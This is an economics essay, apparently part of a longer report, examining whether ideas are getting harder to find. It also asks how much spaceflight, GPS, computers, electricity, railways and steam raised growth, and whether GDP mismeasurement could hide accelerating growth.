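TFP growth in the whole American economy has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has risen many times over. The United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate, as Relihan reported for MIT's business school. If λ is 1, the data imply a β of about 3, so each time productivity doubles, it takes eight times as much research effort to sustain the same percentage growth.

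The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. This is steady growth of about 35% a year. By 2014, maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2. So relative to the gains made, progress got harder much more slowly in chips than in the economy as a whole. For corn and soybean yields, β is around 6 or 7.

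Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the chip result depends on assuming that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year by 2014 as in 1971. The transistor curve is the same under both assumptions. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of Bloom et al's paper, likewise asks why the percentage version should be the benchmark.

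The choice of unit is also inconsistent. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life saved, because life expectancy has tended to rise by fixed amounts. Guzey and colleagues object that crop yields have also risen by fixed amounts, yet the paper measures their growth in percentages. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

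That is a good reason to distrust the word "ideas", but it matters less for the singularity hypothesis, which is about growth rates. Keeping transistor counts doubling every two years took many more people, however we define an idea. For the whole economy, the result also holds under a different unit. If TFP measures the stock of ideas and β is 1, a constant number of researchers adds a constant amount to TFP each year. Philippon found roughly constant yearly gains after the war, but the number of researchers was rising steeply, so each gain of the same size took more researchers. This is what Jones means when he says that a β of 3 makes unit improvements harder too.

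Another objection is that progress always slows in old fields while new ones appear. A study of vacuum tubes, for example, would have missed the transistor. Guzey and colleagues quote Nicholas Bloom himself as saying that individual areas will obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear. The case studies do count against one rival theory, in which the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, so that each product gets a constant amount of research. Contrary to that theory, research on chips grew 18-fold without speeding up progress. But the case for the economy as a whole still depends on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. Jones's own examples partly support their view. TFP fell in Italy and Spain for two decades, and since those countries surely didn't forget what they knew, he attributes the fall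 to a worse allocation of workers and capital.

The count of researchers is also uncertain. Jones suspects that official figures miss much research effort, such as the work of starting a new firm. Most measured research is in manufacturing, which employs less than 10% of American workers. If part of the recorded increase is work that people used to do without calling it research, research effort has grown less than recorded, and the estimate of β is too high.

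The newest challenge comes from Fort and colleagues, who found, as mentioned earlier, that patents per unit of research have been rising. They tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link stayed about as strong throughout. This would mean the problem lies in some other source of firms' growth rather than in finding ideas. But patents don't all represent the same amount of knowledge, and firms may now be patenting smaller advances.

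*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on an online forum about progress, argues that ideas are getting harder to find but that people have also become better at finding them. It says the long historical acceleration shows that the improvement usually outweighs the added difficulty, and that the recent slowdown is an aberration. But for most of history, the search for ideas expanded at least partly because extra output fed more people. That link has since broken, so growth before 1960 is weak evidence that the search will keep expanding fast enough to offset the added difficulty.

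### Growth from sources that run out

If population growth is the only permanent source of growth, it might seem that population must explain most of the growth since the war. Jones finds that it explains very little. He divides the roughly 2% a year by which American GDP per person has grown since 1950 as follows:

| Source | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
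| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

The figure for education is the easiest to check. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or a little under a year per decade. A year of schooling raises a worker's output by roughly 5% to 7%, so the increase added about half a percentage point to annual growth in output per worker. That increase has largely stopped. The shares of young Americans who finish high school and university have hardly changed since the 1990s.

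The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62%, mainly because more women took jobs. The 0.3 points for better use of talent come from a study of declining discrimination against women and Black Americans. Jones says he "pencils in" this figure because other research suggests that manufacturing has become less efficient at allocating resources.

This leaves 1 point for new ideas. To divide it, Jones needs both γ and the growth rate of research intensity, which is the share of people doing research. The data can't determine both, so he sets γ at one-third. The labour force grew by about 1% a year, so it accounts for a third of a point, and he attributes the other two-thirds to rising research intensity.

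A different γ would change the split. If γ were one-half, population growth and research intensity would each contribute half a percentage point. If it were 1, population growth would contribute the full percentage point and research intensity nothing. Even then, half of the 2% would come from education, employment and better use of talent. With Jones's value, more than 80% comes from changes that raise the level of income but can't permanently raise its growth rate.

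If all of these changes stopped and the labour force kept growing by 1% a year, growth per person would eventually fall to about 0.3%. If the population also stopped growing, it would fall towards zero. This need not happen soon, because only a small share of people do research and that share could rise for a long time. For example, if 1% of workers did research and that share grew by 2% a year, it would take more than a century to reach 10%. Jones also expects new researchers to come from groups who have had little chance to become inventors, such as women and people in China and India.

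In 1995 Jones thought that only an astonishing coincidence could make so many influences on growth cancel out. His equation makes this somewhat less surprising. If research effort grows faster for a while, ideas accumulate faster, which makes further progress harder and pulls growth back down. Any steady increase in research effort therefore eventually leads to steady growth. The nearly straight line of American GDP per person may thus result from rapidly rising research effort offset by a falling return to each researcher. The line doesn't prove that invention has a constant pace of its own, or that growth would stay at 2% if research effort stopped rising.

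## How large a spike would spaceflight or the personal computer leave in GDP growth?

Neither the Moon landings nor the arrival of the personal computer stands out on the nearly straight line of American GDP per person. This is evidence against the importance of these technologies only if an important technology would have visibly changed the line. Growth economics has a simple rule for estimating how large that change should be.

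### From one industry to the whole economy

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how a small productivity gain in one industry affects a competitive economy:

growth of aggregate TFP = (industry's sales / GDP) × growth of the industry's TFP

Suppose an industry's sales equal 3% of GDP and its productivity rises by 10%. It can now make the same output with roughly 10% fewer inputs. In a competitive economy, an industry's inputs cost about as much as its output sells for, so this frees resources worth about 0.3% of GDP for other industries, and aggregate TFP rises by about 0.3%. This calculation uses total sales, including the cost of materials bought from other firms, because the industry needs fewer of those too.

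The rule leaves out nearly everything else one might expect to matter. According to a research essay in EconomicDynamics (2021), the effect of a small gain does not depend on how easily customers can find substitutes, how long the supply chains are, or how quickly workers can change jobs.

A single productivity gain raises output only once, so an industry adds to growth year after year only if it keeps improving. An industry with sales of 3% of GDP would have to raise its productivity by 33% a year to add one percentage point to annual GDP growth. The singularity hypothesis requires the growth rate to keep rising, so the improvement would have to keep accelerating or keep spreading to more of the economy.

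Two further effects make the total larger. Higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more machinery, so if owners of capital receive a third of national income, a 1% gain in TFP eventually raises output by about 1.5% in Solow's growth model. A technology can also raise productivity in the industries that use it. If cheaper computers allow banks to reorganize their work, the resulting productivity gain is weighted by the sales of banks rather than those of computer makers.

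### When the rule fails

Hulten's rule is exact only for very small changes. Walmart and the entire US electricity industry have about the same sales, roughly 3% of GDP, so the rule gives them equal weight. But Walmart's customers could go to other shops if it had trouble, while firms would bid up the price of the remaining electricity if power stations failed. Electricity's share of spending would then rise sharply, and each further loss would do more damage.

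For a large change, the average of the industry's sales share before and after gives a better approximation. If productivity in electricity fell by 20% and its share rose from 3% to 9%, the loss would be about 1.2% of output instead of the 0.6% implied by the initial share. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, find that accounting for such changes in share almost triples the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. When productivity improves, spending on a product often shrinks as it gets cheaper, so using the initial share tends to overstate large gains.

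The rule also fails when resources are already poorly allocated. Firms that charge far more than their costs produce less than would be best for society. Output therefore rises by more than the rule implies if a new technology helps these firms expand, and by less if it draws workers away from them. According to the EconomicDynamics essay, better allocation of resources between firms accounted for about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2014, mainly because firms with high markups got larger.

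Hulten's rule is also hard to apply to a completely new product, because the product's sales start at zero. Nobody could have used the rule in 1975 to predict the effect of personal computers. It is more useful afterwards, as a check on how much a technology could have contributed.

### The space programme

NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.933 billion in 1966 (Kantor and Whalley 2023, *Moonshot*). American GDP in 1966 was $813.4 billion (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product*), so NASA's spending peaked at 0.73% of GDP, up from 0.13% in 1961. The share rose by about 0.12 percentage points a year while NASA built up the Moon programme.

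Some annual increases were larger. *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists the amounts that Congress authorized NASA to commit each fiscal year, which differ somewhat from what the agency spent. The largest increase came in 1963, when the amount doubled from $1.8 billion to $3.7 billion, a rise equal to about 0.3% of GDP. By 1970 the amount was 28% below its 1966 level, and its share of GDP had fallen from 0.64% to 0.35%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Adding military and other government space programmes raises the 1966 share only to 0.86%.

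Government spending on goods and wages counts towards GDP at cost, whether or not it produces anything useful later. But an engineer who builds rockets can't design aircraft at the same time, so GDP may rise by less than the amount spent. It may rise by more, because newly hired workers spend their wages. Economists call the rise in output per dollar of spending the fiscal multiplier.

This multiplier is uncertain. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft put it at 1.6, but in an interview about the published paper, the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), they give about 0.3. NASA's largest yearly budget increase would have added about 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth with the lower figure and about 0.5 with the higher one. Real GDP grew by 6.1% in 1962, 4.4% in 1963 and 5.8% in 1964 (FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*). Growth slowed in 1963, the year NASA's budget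 grew fastest, because the rest of the economy mattered much more.

The technologies developed for the programme might have had larger effects later. Kantor and Whalley looked for such spin-offs, but NASA gave its contracts to firms that were already good at the relevant technologies and might have grown quickly anyway. They therefore needed a measure, independent of NASA's choices, of who was likely to receive contracts. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out what technologies a space race required, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the industries and counties that already specialized in them. They compared these industries and counties with others from 1947 to 1992.

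Employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by about 35% to 50% relative to the others. But other industries in the same counties gained little, as did neighbouring counties, and there was little sign of higher productivity even by the early 1990s. The published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025), describes the programme's economic effects as modest. Kantor attributes this to the engineers mostly combining existing ideas and speeding up their development.

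These comparisons can miss benefits that spread quickly to the whole country. According to the 2023 draft, they also leave out gains outside manufacturing, gains abroad, and the effects of research at universities and NASA's own centres. The true benefits are probably larger than the study could detect.

Even much more favourable estimates imply no large spike. In a 1976 study for NASA, the forecasting firm Chase Econometric Associates estimated that the agency's research spending earned a return of 43% a year. The General Accounting Office, the government's auditor, warned a year later that the study might overstate the benefits. If NASA had earned that return on the entire $40 billion that Congress authorized for it between 1959 and 1970, the benefit would have been about $17 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP in 1970. If this benefit had built up evenly over ten years, it would have added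 0.16 percentage points to annual growth.

### Satellites

Satellites should be considered separately from Moon rockets because far more people use them in their work. Their largest economic effects also came decades after the Moon landings. The US Defense Department built the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose receivers calculate their position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Telecommunications networks use the same signals to synchronize their equipment.

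In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (2019), the research institute RTI International estimated that GPS had brought the American private sector $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, about 90% of them after 2010. For 2010–2017, that averages roughly 0.9% of GDP a year. If the benefit had grown steadily from zero over those eight years and all of it had counted towards GDP, it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. The true addition must have been smaller, because GDP excludes some of the benefits, such as less time spent lost on the road.

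RTI also estimated that losing GPS would initially cost about $1 billion a day, a rate equivalent to almost 2% of GDP a year. So the sudden loss of a technology can be more visible in the statistics than its arrival, because people adapt their work to a new technology gradually but an outage would hit them before they could go back to other methods.

### Computers before 1995

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity had grown much more slowly since the early 1970s than before. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

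Computer purchases themselves were visible in GDP, at least in the revised figures available now. The table shows GDP growth with and without computers, along with the growth of computer sales. The data excluding computers come from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product Excluding Final Sales of Computers*, and the sales data come from its companion *Real Gross Domestic Product* series for final sales of computers. All figures are simple averages of yearly growth.

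| Period | Computer sales | Real GDP | GDP without computers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1984 | 48% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0.3 |
| 1985–1994 | 19% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| 1995–1999 | 51% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.4 |
| 2000–2004 | 15% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 0.1 |
| 2005–2024 | 10% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0 |

Real computer sales rise this fast mainly because statisticians adjust prices for quality. If a new model costs the same as the old one but is twice as powerful, they count it as more output. Even so, sales growth of about 50% a year in the late 1990s added only 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth, which implies that computers made up a little under 1% of GDP.

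The same arithmetic resolves much of the paradox. Growth accounting weights computers, like other capital, by their share of national income. In 1994 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, found that computing equipment made up only about 2% of American firms' capital and had contributed less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth since 1970. Although computers were everywhere, as Solow wrote, firms still had far more money invested in buildings, vehicles and other machinery.

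### The productivity surge of 1995–2004

Productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, and two teams of economists traced where the increase had come from. Oliner and Sichel published their estimates in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh published theirs the same year in *Raising the Speed Limit*. Both divided the growth of output per hour into the effects of more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce and TFP:

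| Percentage points per year | Oliner and Sichel, 1991–95 | Oliner and Sichel, 1996–99 | Jorgenson and Stiroh, 1990–95 | Jorgenson and Stiroh, 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| More skilled workforce | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| TFP | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.54 | 2.57 | 1.37 | 2.37 |

The two breakdowns are very similar, although Jorgenson and Stiroh use a broader definition of the economy. In both, labour productivity growth rose by about one percentage point. Oliner and Sichel attribute 0.45 points of this to firms' greater use of computers, software and communications equipment, and roughly another quarter of a point to faster progress in making computers and the chips inside them. Information technology thus explains about two-thirds of the increase. Jorgenson and Stiroh attribute about 0.2 points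 of the rise in TFP growth to the production of information technology and leave most of that rise unexplained.

The unexplained part may have come from better ways of using computers or had nothing to do with them. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that most of the gains came from making computers and other durable goods, and that the economic boom accounted for much of the rest. But productivity kept growing fast after the boom ended, even though computer sales grew much more slowly. Some economists took this as evidence that companies had needed several years to reorganize around the computers they had bought. Others pointed out that falling profits had forced companies to cut costs.

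The surge lasted about a decade. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel compared it with the periods on either side:

| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth per year | 1.56% | 3.06% | 1.56% |
| Points due to making and using information technology | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |

Information technology accounts for about half of the rise in productivity growth after 1995 and slightly more than half of the fall after 2004. Productivity growth returned to exactly its old rate, as it would after a one-off gain in the level of output. Nine years of growth that was 1.5 percentage points faster left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. Nothing in these figures suggests that the computers of that period made later growth faster.

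### How long electric motors took

The economic historian Paul David offered another explanation of the Solow paradox in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that a general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity because people first have to redesign their work around it. His main example was the electric motor.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long shaft near the ceiling. Belts connected the shaft to the machines, which had to stand close to it, so factories had several storeys and were laid out to suit the shafts rather than the work. Many owners first used electricity to replace the steam engine with one big motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else. Factories gained much more when each machine had its own small motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-storey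 buildings, and stop one without stopping the others.

Thomas Edison opened his first American central power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They reached about half only around 1920, partly because it made no sense to tear down a working factory just to improve its layout.

Productivity gains finally came in the 1920s, when annual TFP growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher than in the previous decade. David found that the growing capacity of electric motors statistically accounted for about half of that increase. If manufacturing made up about a quarter of the economy, electric motors added roughly 0.6 points to the annual growth of total output.

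The surge after 1995 fits David's comparison well. But computer prices fell far faster than motor prices, and firms could replace computers every few years, so old equipment should have been less of an obstacle. The idea of a delay is also hard to test unless someone says in advance how long it will last, because any technology that has not raised productivity might still do so later.

### Railways and steam

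In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel tested the view, held by many historians, that railways were indispensable to American growth. He estimated what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 without them, with boats carrying much of it on rivers and canals and wagons taking it the rest of the way. He allowed for slower journeys and for canals that froze in winter, then compared the total with what people paid to use the railways. He concluded that railways saved the country less than 5% of its annual output. Spread over the 60 years since the first American lines opened, that saving adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

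Fogel's method is similar to Hulten's rule, and it misses gains from moving resources to better uses. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg included these gains in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024). In their model, manufacturers produced too little, and railways helped them expand by giving them access to larger markets. They estimate that American productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower without railways. Over 60 years, this comes to about half a percentage point of growth a year, several times what Fogel's figure implies. The difference comes largely from how badly the economy allocated resources before the railways arrived, which is hard to measure.

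Steam power in Britain had an even slower start than electricity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), estimates that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. The early engines burned a lot of coal, and few industries outside mining and textiles used them. Steam's contribution reached 0.2 points a year between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, a century after Watt's patent. Railways accounted for more than half of the peak contribution.

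British output per person was then growing by about 1% a year, so 0.4 points was a large share of that growth. But steam, the technology most closely associated with the Industrial Revolution, added fewer percentage points to growth than information technology did in the United States after 1995. Crafts's estimates leave out any improvements that steam made possible in industries that did not use it directly.

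### Could anyone see such an effect in the growth figures?

Estimates like these come from adding up the contributions of particular machines and industries. An observer who had only the GDP series would have much more trouble. Consider a technology that raises output by 5% over 20 years, about as much as Fogel's upper limit for the railways but in a third of the time. It adds 0.24 percentage points to annual growth:

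ln(1.05) / 20 = 0.0024

Growth of American real GDP between 1950 and 2024 had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, calculated from the FRED series. If each year's variation is independent of the last, the average over 20 years has a standard error of 2.3/√20, or about 0.5 points. The difference between two such averages has a larger one, because both averages are uncertain:

standard error = 2.3 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.73

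The effect of the technology is therefore only a third of the standard error. Suppose an economist compares growth in the 20 years before the technology with growth in the 20 years when it spreads, using the conventional 5% significance level. She would find a significant difference about 6% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance if the technology had never existed, so the test is almost useless. She would have an even chance of finding an effect only if the technology added about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, enough to raise output by a third over the 20 years.

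More data would help only slowly, because each of the two periods would have to be almost 700 years long to give an even chance of detecting an addition of 0.24 points. Growth has varied less since 1985, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, but that lowers the standard error only to about 0.5 points, still twice the size of the effect. If good and bad years tend to come in runs, these calculations understate the uncertainty.

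Even a large productivity gain can be hard to detect in GDP growth. Between 1995 and 2004, labour productivity grew about twice as fast as in the preceding two decades, yet GDP grew by an average of 3.4% a year, compared with 3.1% between 1985 and 1994. Hours worked grew more slowly in the later decade, which offset most of the productivity gain. The remaining difference of 0.3 points in GDP growth is well within the range of chance.

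So the lack of a spike in GDP growth is almost no evidence that a technology was unimportant. It is better evidence against much larger effects. If a technology had raised growth from 3% to Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, the change would have been clear in less than 20 years of data.

### What would change the growth rate?

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what kind of technology could cause such rapid growth. He starts from the choice between spending and saving. People who expect to be much richer later need a higher return to give up consumption now, which he writes as

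r = p + a·g

Here r is the return that investors require, p is the rate at which they discount the future, a is their aversion to risk, and g is the growth of consumption per person. With p at 3%, a at 1 and g at 2%, investors require a return of 5%. They would have to earn 23% for consumption per person to grow by 20% a year.

The worst project that investors still fund must earn that return. Hanson imagines ranking all possible projects from most to least profitable. Investors fund them in order until the next project would pay less than they require. If a technology makes some of the good projects even better, the return on the last one funded stays the same. The extra profits don't last either, because companies compete for them. Microsoft earned very high profits from its operating system, but only after many firms had spent money competing for that position. A technology can therefore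 make a moderate number of projects far more productive without changing the growth rate.

To raise the return on the last project, a technology would have to improve almost every form of capital, including workers' skills. Bottlenecks make this difficult, because most products need land, materials, energy, machines, several kinds of skilled work, distribution and legal approval. When one of these gets much cheaper, the others soon account for most of the cost. Computers were getting cheaper fast when Hanson wrote, but it still took years to train people who understood both computers and the business that wanted to use them. He also thought that nearly free electricity generation would have only a minor effect at first, because most of the price of power was for delivering it. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that even a spectacular improvement in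 one part of a tractor or a building usually improves the whole only slightly.

Hanson's model is very simple, treating all capital as one substance and assuming that people's patience and attitude to risk don't change. It also seems too strict about smaller changes, since information technology raised annual growth by about a percentage point for nine years without improving nearly everything. But his condition concerns growth many times faster than that, and none of the technologies in this section came close to meeting it.

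He did not rule out a singularity. Many technologies together might gradually raise returns across the whole economy, and he estimated from the rise in saving since 1750 that this could happen around 2150. The estimate extends a trend through only four dates, and the earliest figure comes from two countries. He soon came to expect a much earlier change, based on his model of growth in eras. He thought a single technology might also cause a singularity in principle, but that anyone who predicts this should explain why it would raise returns almost everywhere. Good's machine, which could do all intellectual work, would be a better candidate than a rocket or a personal computer, but it would still depend on land, energy, materials and physical equipment, any of which could become the next bottleneck.

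## Does GDP miss the technological change that matters?

All the evidence so far relies on real GDP or on productivity figures calculated from it. If those figures leave out much of what new technology does, growth could be accelerating unnoticed. Kurzweil conceded in a 2024 book that there was a "productivity puzzle", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued in 2015 that productivity was exploding. In a remark that Nordhaus quotes, he said people overlooked it because "we don't have a good way to measure it".

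### How spending becomes real output

Statisticians mostly calculate real output from what people spend and from a price index:

growth of real output ≈ growth of spending − growth of prices

If spending on phones rises by 5% in a year and the price index for phones falls by 2%, measured real output of phones rises by about 7%. If phone prices really fell by 5% once better quality is taken into account, the true rise was about 10%. An error in the price index therefore causes a roughly equal and opposite error in real output.

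Statisticians usually measure price changes by following the price of the same product from month to month. This works well for a bag of sugar, but when a new model of a product replaces an old one, they have to decide how much of the price difference reflects better quality. For computers, they often use hedonic regression, which estimates from the prices of many models how much buyers pay for features such as speed. These adjustments are large. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) cites then-recent estimates that computer prices fell by 25% to 45% a year.

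Official price indexes can still miss a lot of technological improvement. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) point out that after 2010 the official price index for business PCs fell no faster than the average price firms paid, which would mean that PCs at a given price had not improved in about five years. The official producer price index for storage equipment fell by 12% a year between 1993 and 2014, while the price per gigabyte of hard disks fell by 35% a year.

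A completely new product has no earlier price to compare with. In theory, statisticians could use the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it, but they can't observe that price. New products also often enter price indexes late. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by around 80%.

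Research is even harder to price, because researchers work on something different each year. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) suggests using either a general price index or a combination of research input prices, such as scientists' wages, and a separate estimate of productivity. Using input prices alone would assume that researchers never become more productive. In the paper's example, the data capture neither the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines nor their value in reopening the economy.

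Free services raise a different problem because GDP values products at their market prices, so a free internet search counts as zero. If advertising pays for the search engine, the national accounts treat its output as a service to advertisers, not to the people who use it.

### The price of light

The best-known example of such errors is in Nordhaus's *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994). People buy candles, lamp oil or electricity for light, but a traditional price index tracks the price of the fuel or the lamp. Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs the same as it did ten years ago, but new bulbs produce five times as much light from it. The price of light has then fallen by 80%.

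Nordhaus estimated the efficiency of lighting back to Babylonian times and used it to calculate the price of light itself. He found that traditional indexes overstated the growth in the price of light since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. They therefore understated the growth in the output of light by the same factor, an average error of 3.6% to 3.9% a year over about 190 years.

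Light is only a small part of what people buy, and few products have improved as much, so the error for the whole economy must be far smaller. Nordhaus concluded only that growth in real wages and output since the Industrial Revolution may have been significantly understated. De Long's adjustment for new goods, discussed earlier, rests on the same argument. But neither shows that growth has been rising recently, because growth could have been understated by a similar amount in every decade of the past two centuries.

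### The error has to grow

The relation between true and measured growth is simple:

true growth = measured growth + understatement

If statisticians miss one percentage point of growth every year, true growth is one point higher than the official figure but follows the same trend. Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if the understatement increases. For example, if measured growth stays at 3% for ten years while true growth follows the accelerating curve with B at 0.55, the understatement has to rise by 0.6 percentage points.

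The American slowdown after 2004, described in the previous section, is a good test because many new digital products appeared at the same time. Labour productivity growth in the business sector fell by 1.8 percentage points. The understatement of growth would have had to rise by the same amount for true growth to have held steady, and by more for it to have accelerated. Byrne and colleagues calculate that without the slowdown, business output would have been $3 trillion, or 24%, higher by 2015. With data up to 2019, Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) put the shortfall in GDP at about $4.2 trillion.

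The understatement was already large before 2004. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, which examined the consumer price index, estimated that it missed quality improvements in new goods worth at least half a percentage point a year. Byrne and colleagues therefore corrected the figures for both periods. They used outside research on the prices of computers and communications equipment, made rougher assumptions about software and specialized equipment, and added spending on intangible investments such as training and reorganization. They also made small corrections for other changes, including faster internet connections and the growth of international trade. The table adds these corrections one after another:

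| Labour productivity growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 |
| With corrected prices for computers and communications equipment | 3.53% | 1.57% | 1.96 |
| Plus specialized equipment and software | 3.64% | 1.63% | 2.01 |
| Plus more intangible investment | 3.75% | 1.62% | 2.13 |
| Plus the other corrections (approximate) | 3.65% | 1.72% | 1.93 |

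Growth is higher in both periods after the corrections, but the slowdown is slightly larger. Errors in computer prices grew after 2004, but by then the United States imported most of its computers, and GDP counts only domestic production. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. A 10-point error in their prices would have lowered measured growth by 0.29 points in the late 1990s but only 0.05 points in 2014.

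The corrections change TFP even less, because investment goods are both an output and an input. Suppose investment is 20% of output, capital's share of income is a third, and statisticians miss 3 points of annual growth in investment. True output then grows 0.6 points faster than measured. Eventually the capital stock also grows 3 points faster, which adds 1 point to capital's contribution to output growth. True TFP growth is therefore 0.4 points lower than the official figure. In the years before the capital stock catches up, the official figure can instead be too low.

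Industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as manufacturing, retail and utilities, also slowed. The study is weakest on software, whose prices are especially uncertain and which grew from 39% to 48% of investment in information technology. Byrne and colleagues tried assuming that software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than the official figures after 2004, with no change for earlier years. Even this raised labour productivity growth by only about 0.1 percentage points.

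Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, looked for indirect signs of growing mismeasurement. If uncounted digital products explained the productivity slowdown, it should have been worse in countries that used them more, but he found no such pattern. The industries that make digital technology would also have had to grow several times as fast as official figures show. NBER's *Is the US Productivity Slowdown a Mirage?* (2016) summarizes his conclusion that errors in digital prices and quantities cannot account for the slowdown.

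Philippe Aghion and four co-authors studied a more general error. When a product disappears from the shops, statisticians often assume that its price would have risen as fast as the prices of products still on sale. But many products disappear because a competitor has launched something better or cheaper. When this happens, surviving producers should lose market share to newcomers, and the size of that loss indicates how much growth is missing from the statistics. The economists used American data for 1983–2013 to estimate that about half a percentage point of growth was missing each year. This error is large, but it did not grow much after 2005, so it explains little of the slowdown.

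### How much are free services worth?

Most of these corrections leave out the free services that Varian had in mind. Nordhaus considers them in his 2015 paper on the singularity. He first sets aside what firms use. If free internet services help an airline schedule its planes better, the gain appears in the airline's own measured productivity. Firms bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002. (Some of those purchases were investment goods, which count towards GDP directly, so this argument doesn't cover everything Byrne and colleagues corrected.)

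The remaining purchases, by consumers, came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that statisticians understate productivity growth for these products by 10% a year, which he considers an upper bound. They would then understate total productivity growth by 0.25 percentage points a year. His working paper gives 0.025, a tenth of the correct figure. Even 0.25 points is only about a seventh of the slowdown, and the error would explain that much only if it had been zero before 2004.

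Nordhaus values free services by the time people spend on them. He assumes that 245 million American adults each spend 1.5 hours a day on the internet and that a third of this time is personal use. He values an hour online at $18 and the activity it replaces, such as watching television, at half that, so the gain is $9 an hour. He puts the total at about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of GDP. If the value was zero in 1995, official figures have understated growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year since then.

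However, his assumptions actually give a total of about $400 billion:

1.5 hours × 365 days × 1/3 × $9 × 245 million ≈ $402 billion

This is three times his figure, so he may have applied the one-third share for personal use twice. The corrected total is a little over 2% of GDP and adds about 0.11 points a year to growth. This is still far too little to hide an acceleration, although the estimate depends heavily on the assumed value of an hour.

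Another estimate based on time, by Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, is larger. They calculate that free digital services brought Americans an additional $25 billion of benefits each year, on average, between 2002 and 2011. Byrne and colleagues convert this to about 0.3 percentage points of annual growth in business output, a sixth of the slowdown. But they don't think these benefits belong in business output, because people produce them largely with their own free time, much as they produce the benefits of playing football with their children.

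The largest estimates come from asking people how much they would have to be paid to give something up, as Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers did in large online surveys. In 2017 the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year and about $8,400 to go without email. Multiplying the figure for search engines alone by 250 million adults gives about $4.4 trillion, roughly as much as the output missing because of the slowdown.

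But this is the value of having search engines at all, and Americans were already using them in 2004. Growth depends on how much the value increases each year. In *GDP-B* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis, Eggers and two colleagues proposed a measure that adds such increases to conventional GDP growth. They estimated that Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth. Offsetting the slowdown would take at least 16 new services as valuable as Facebook.

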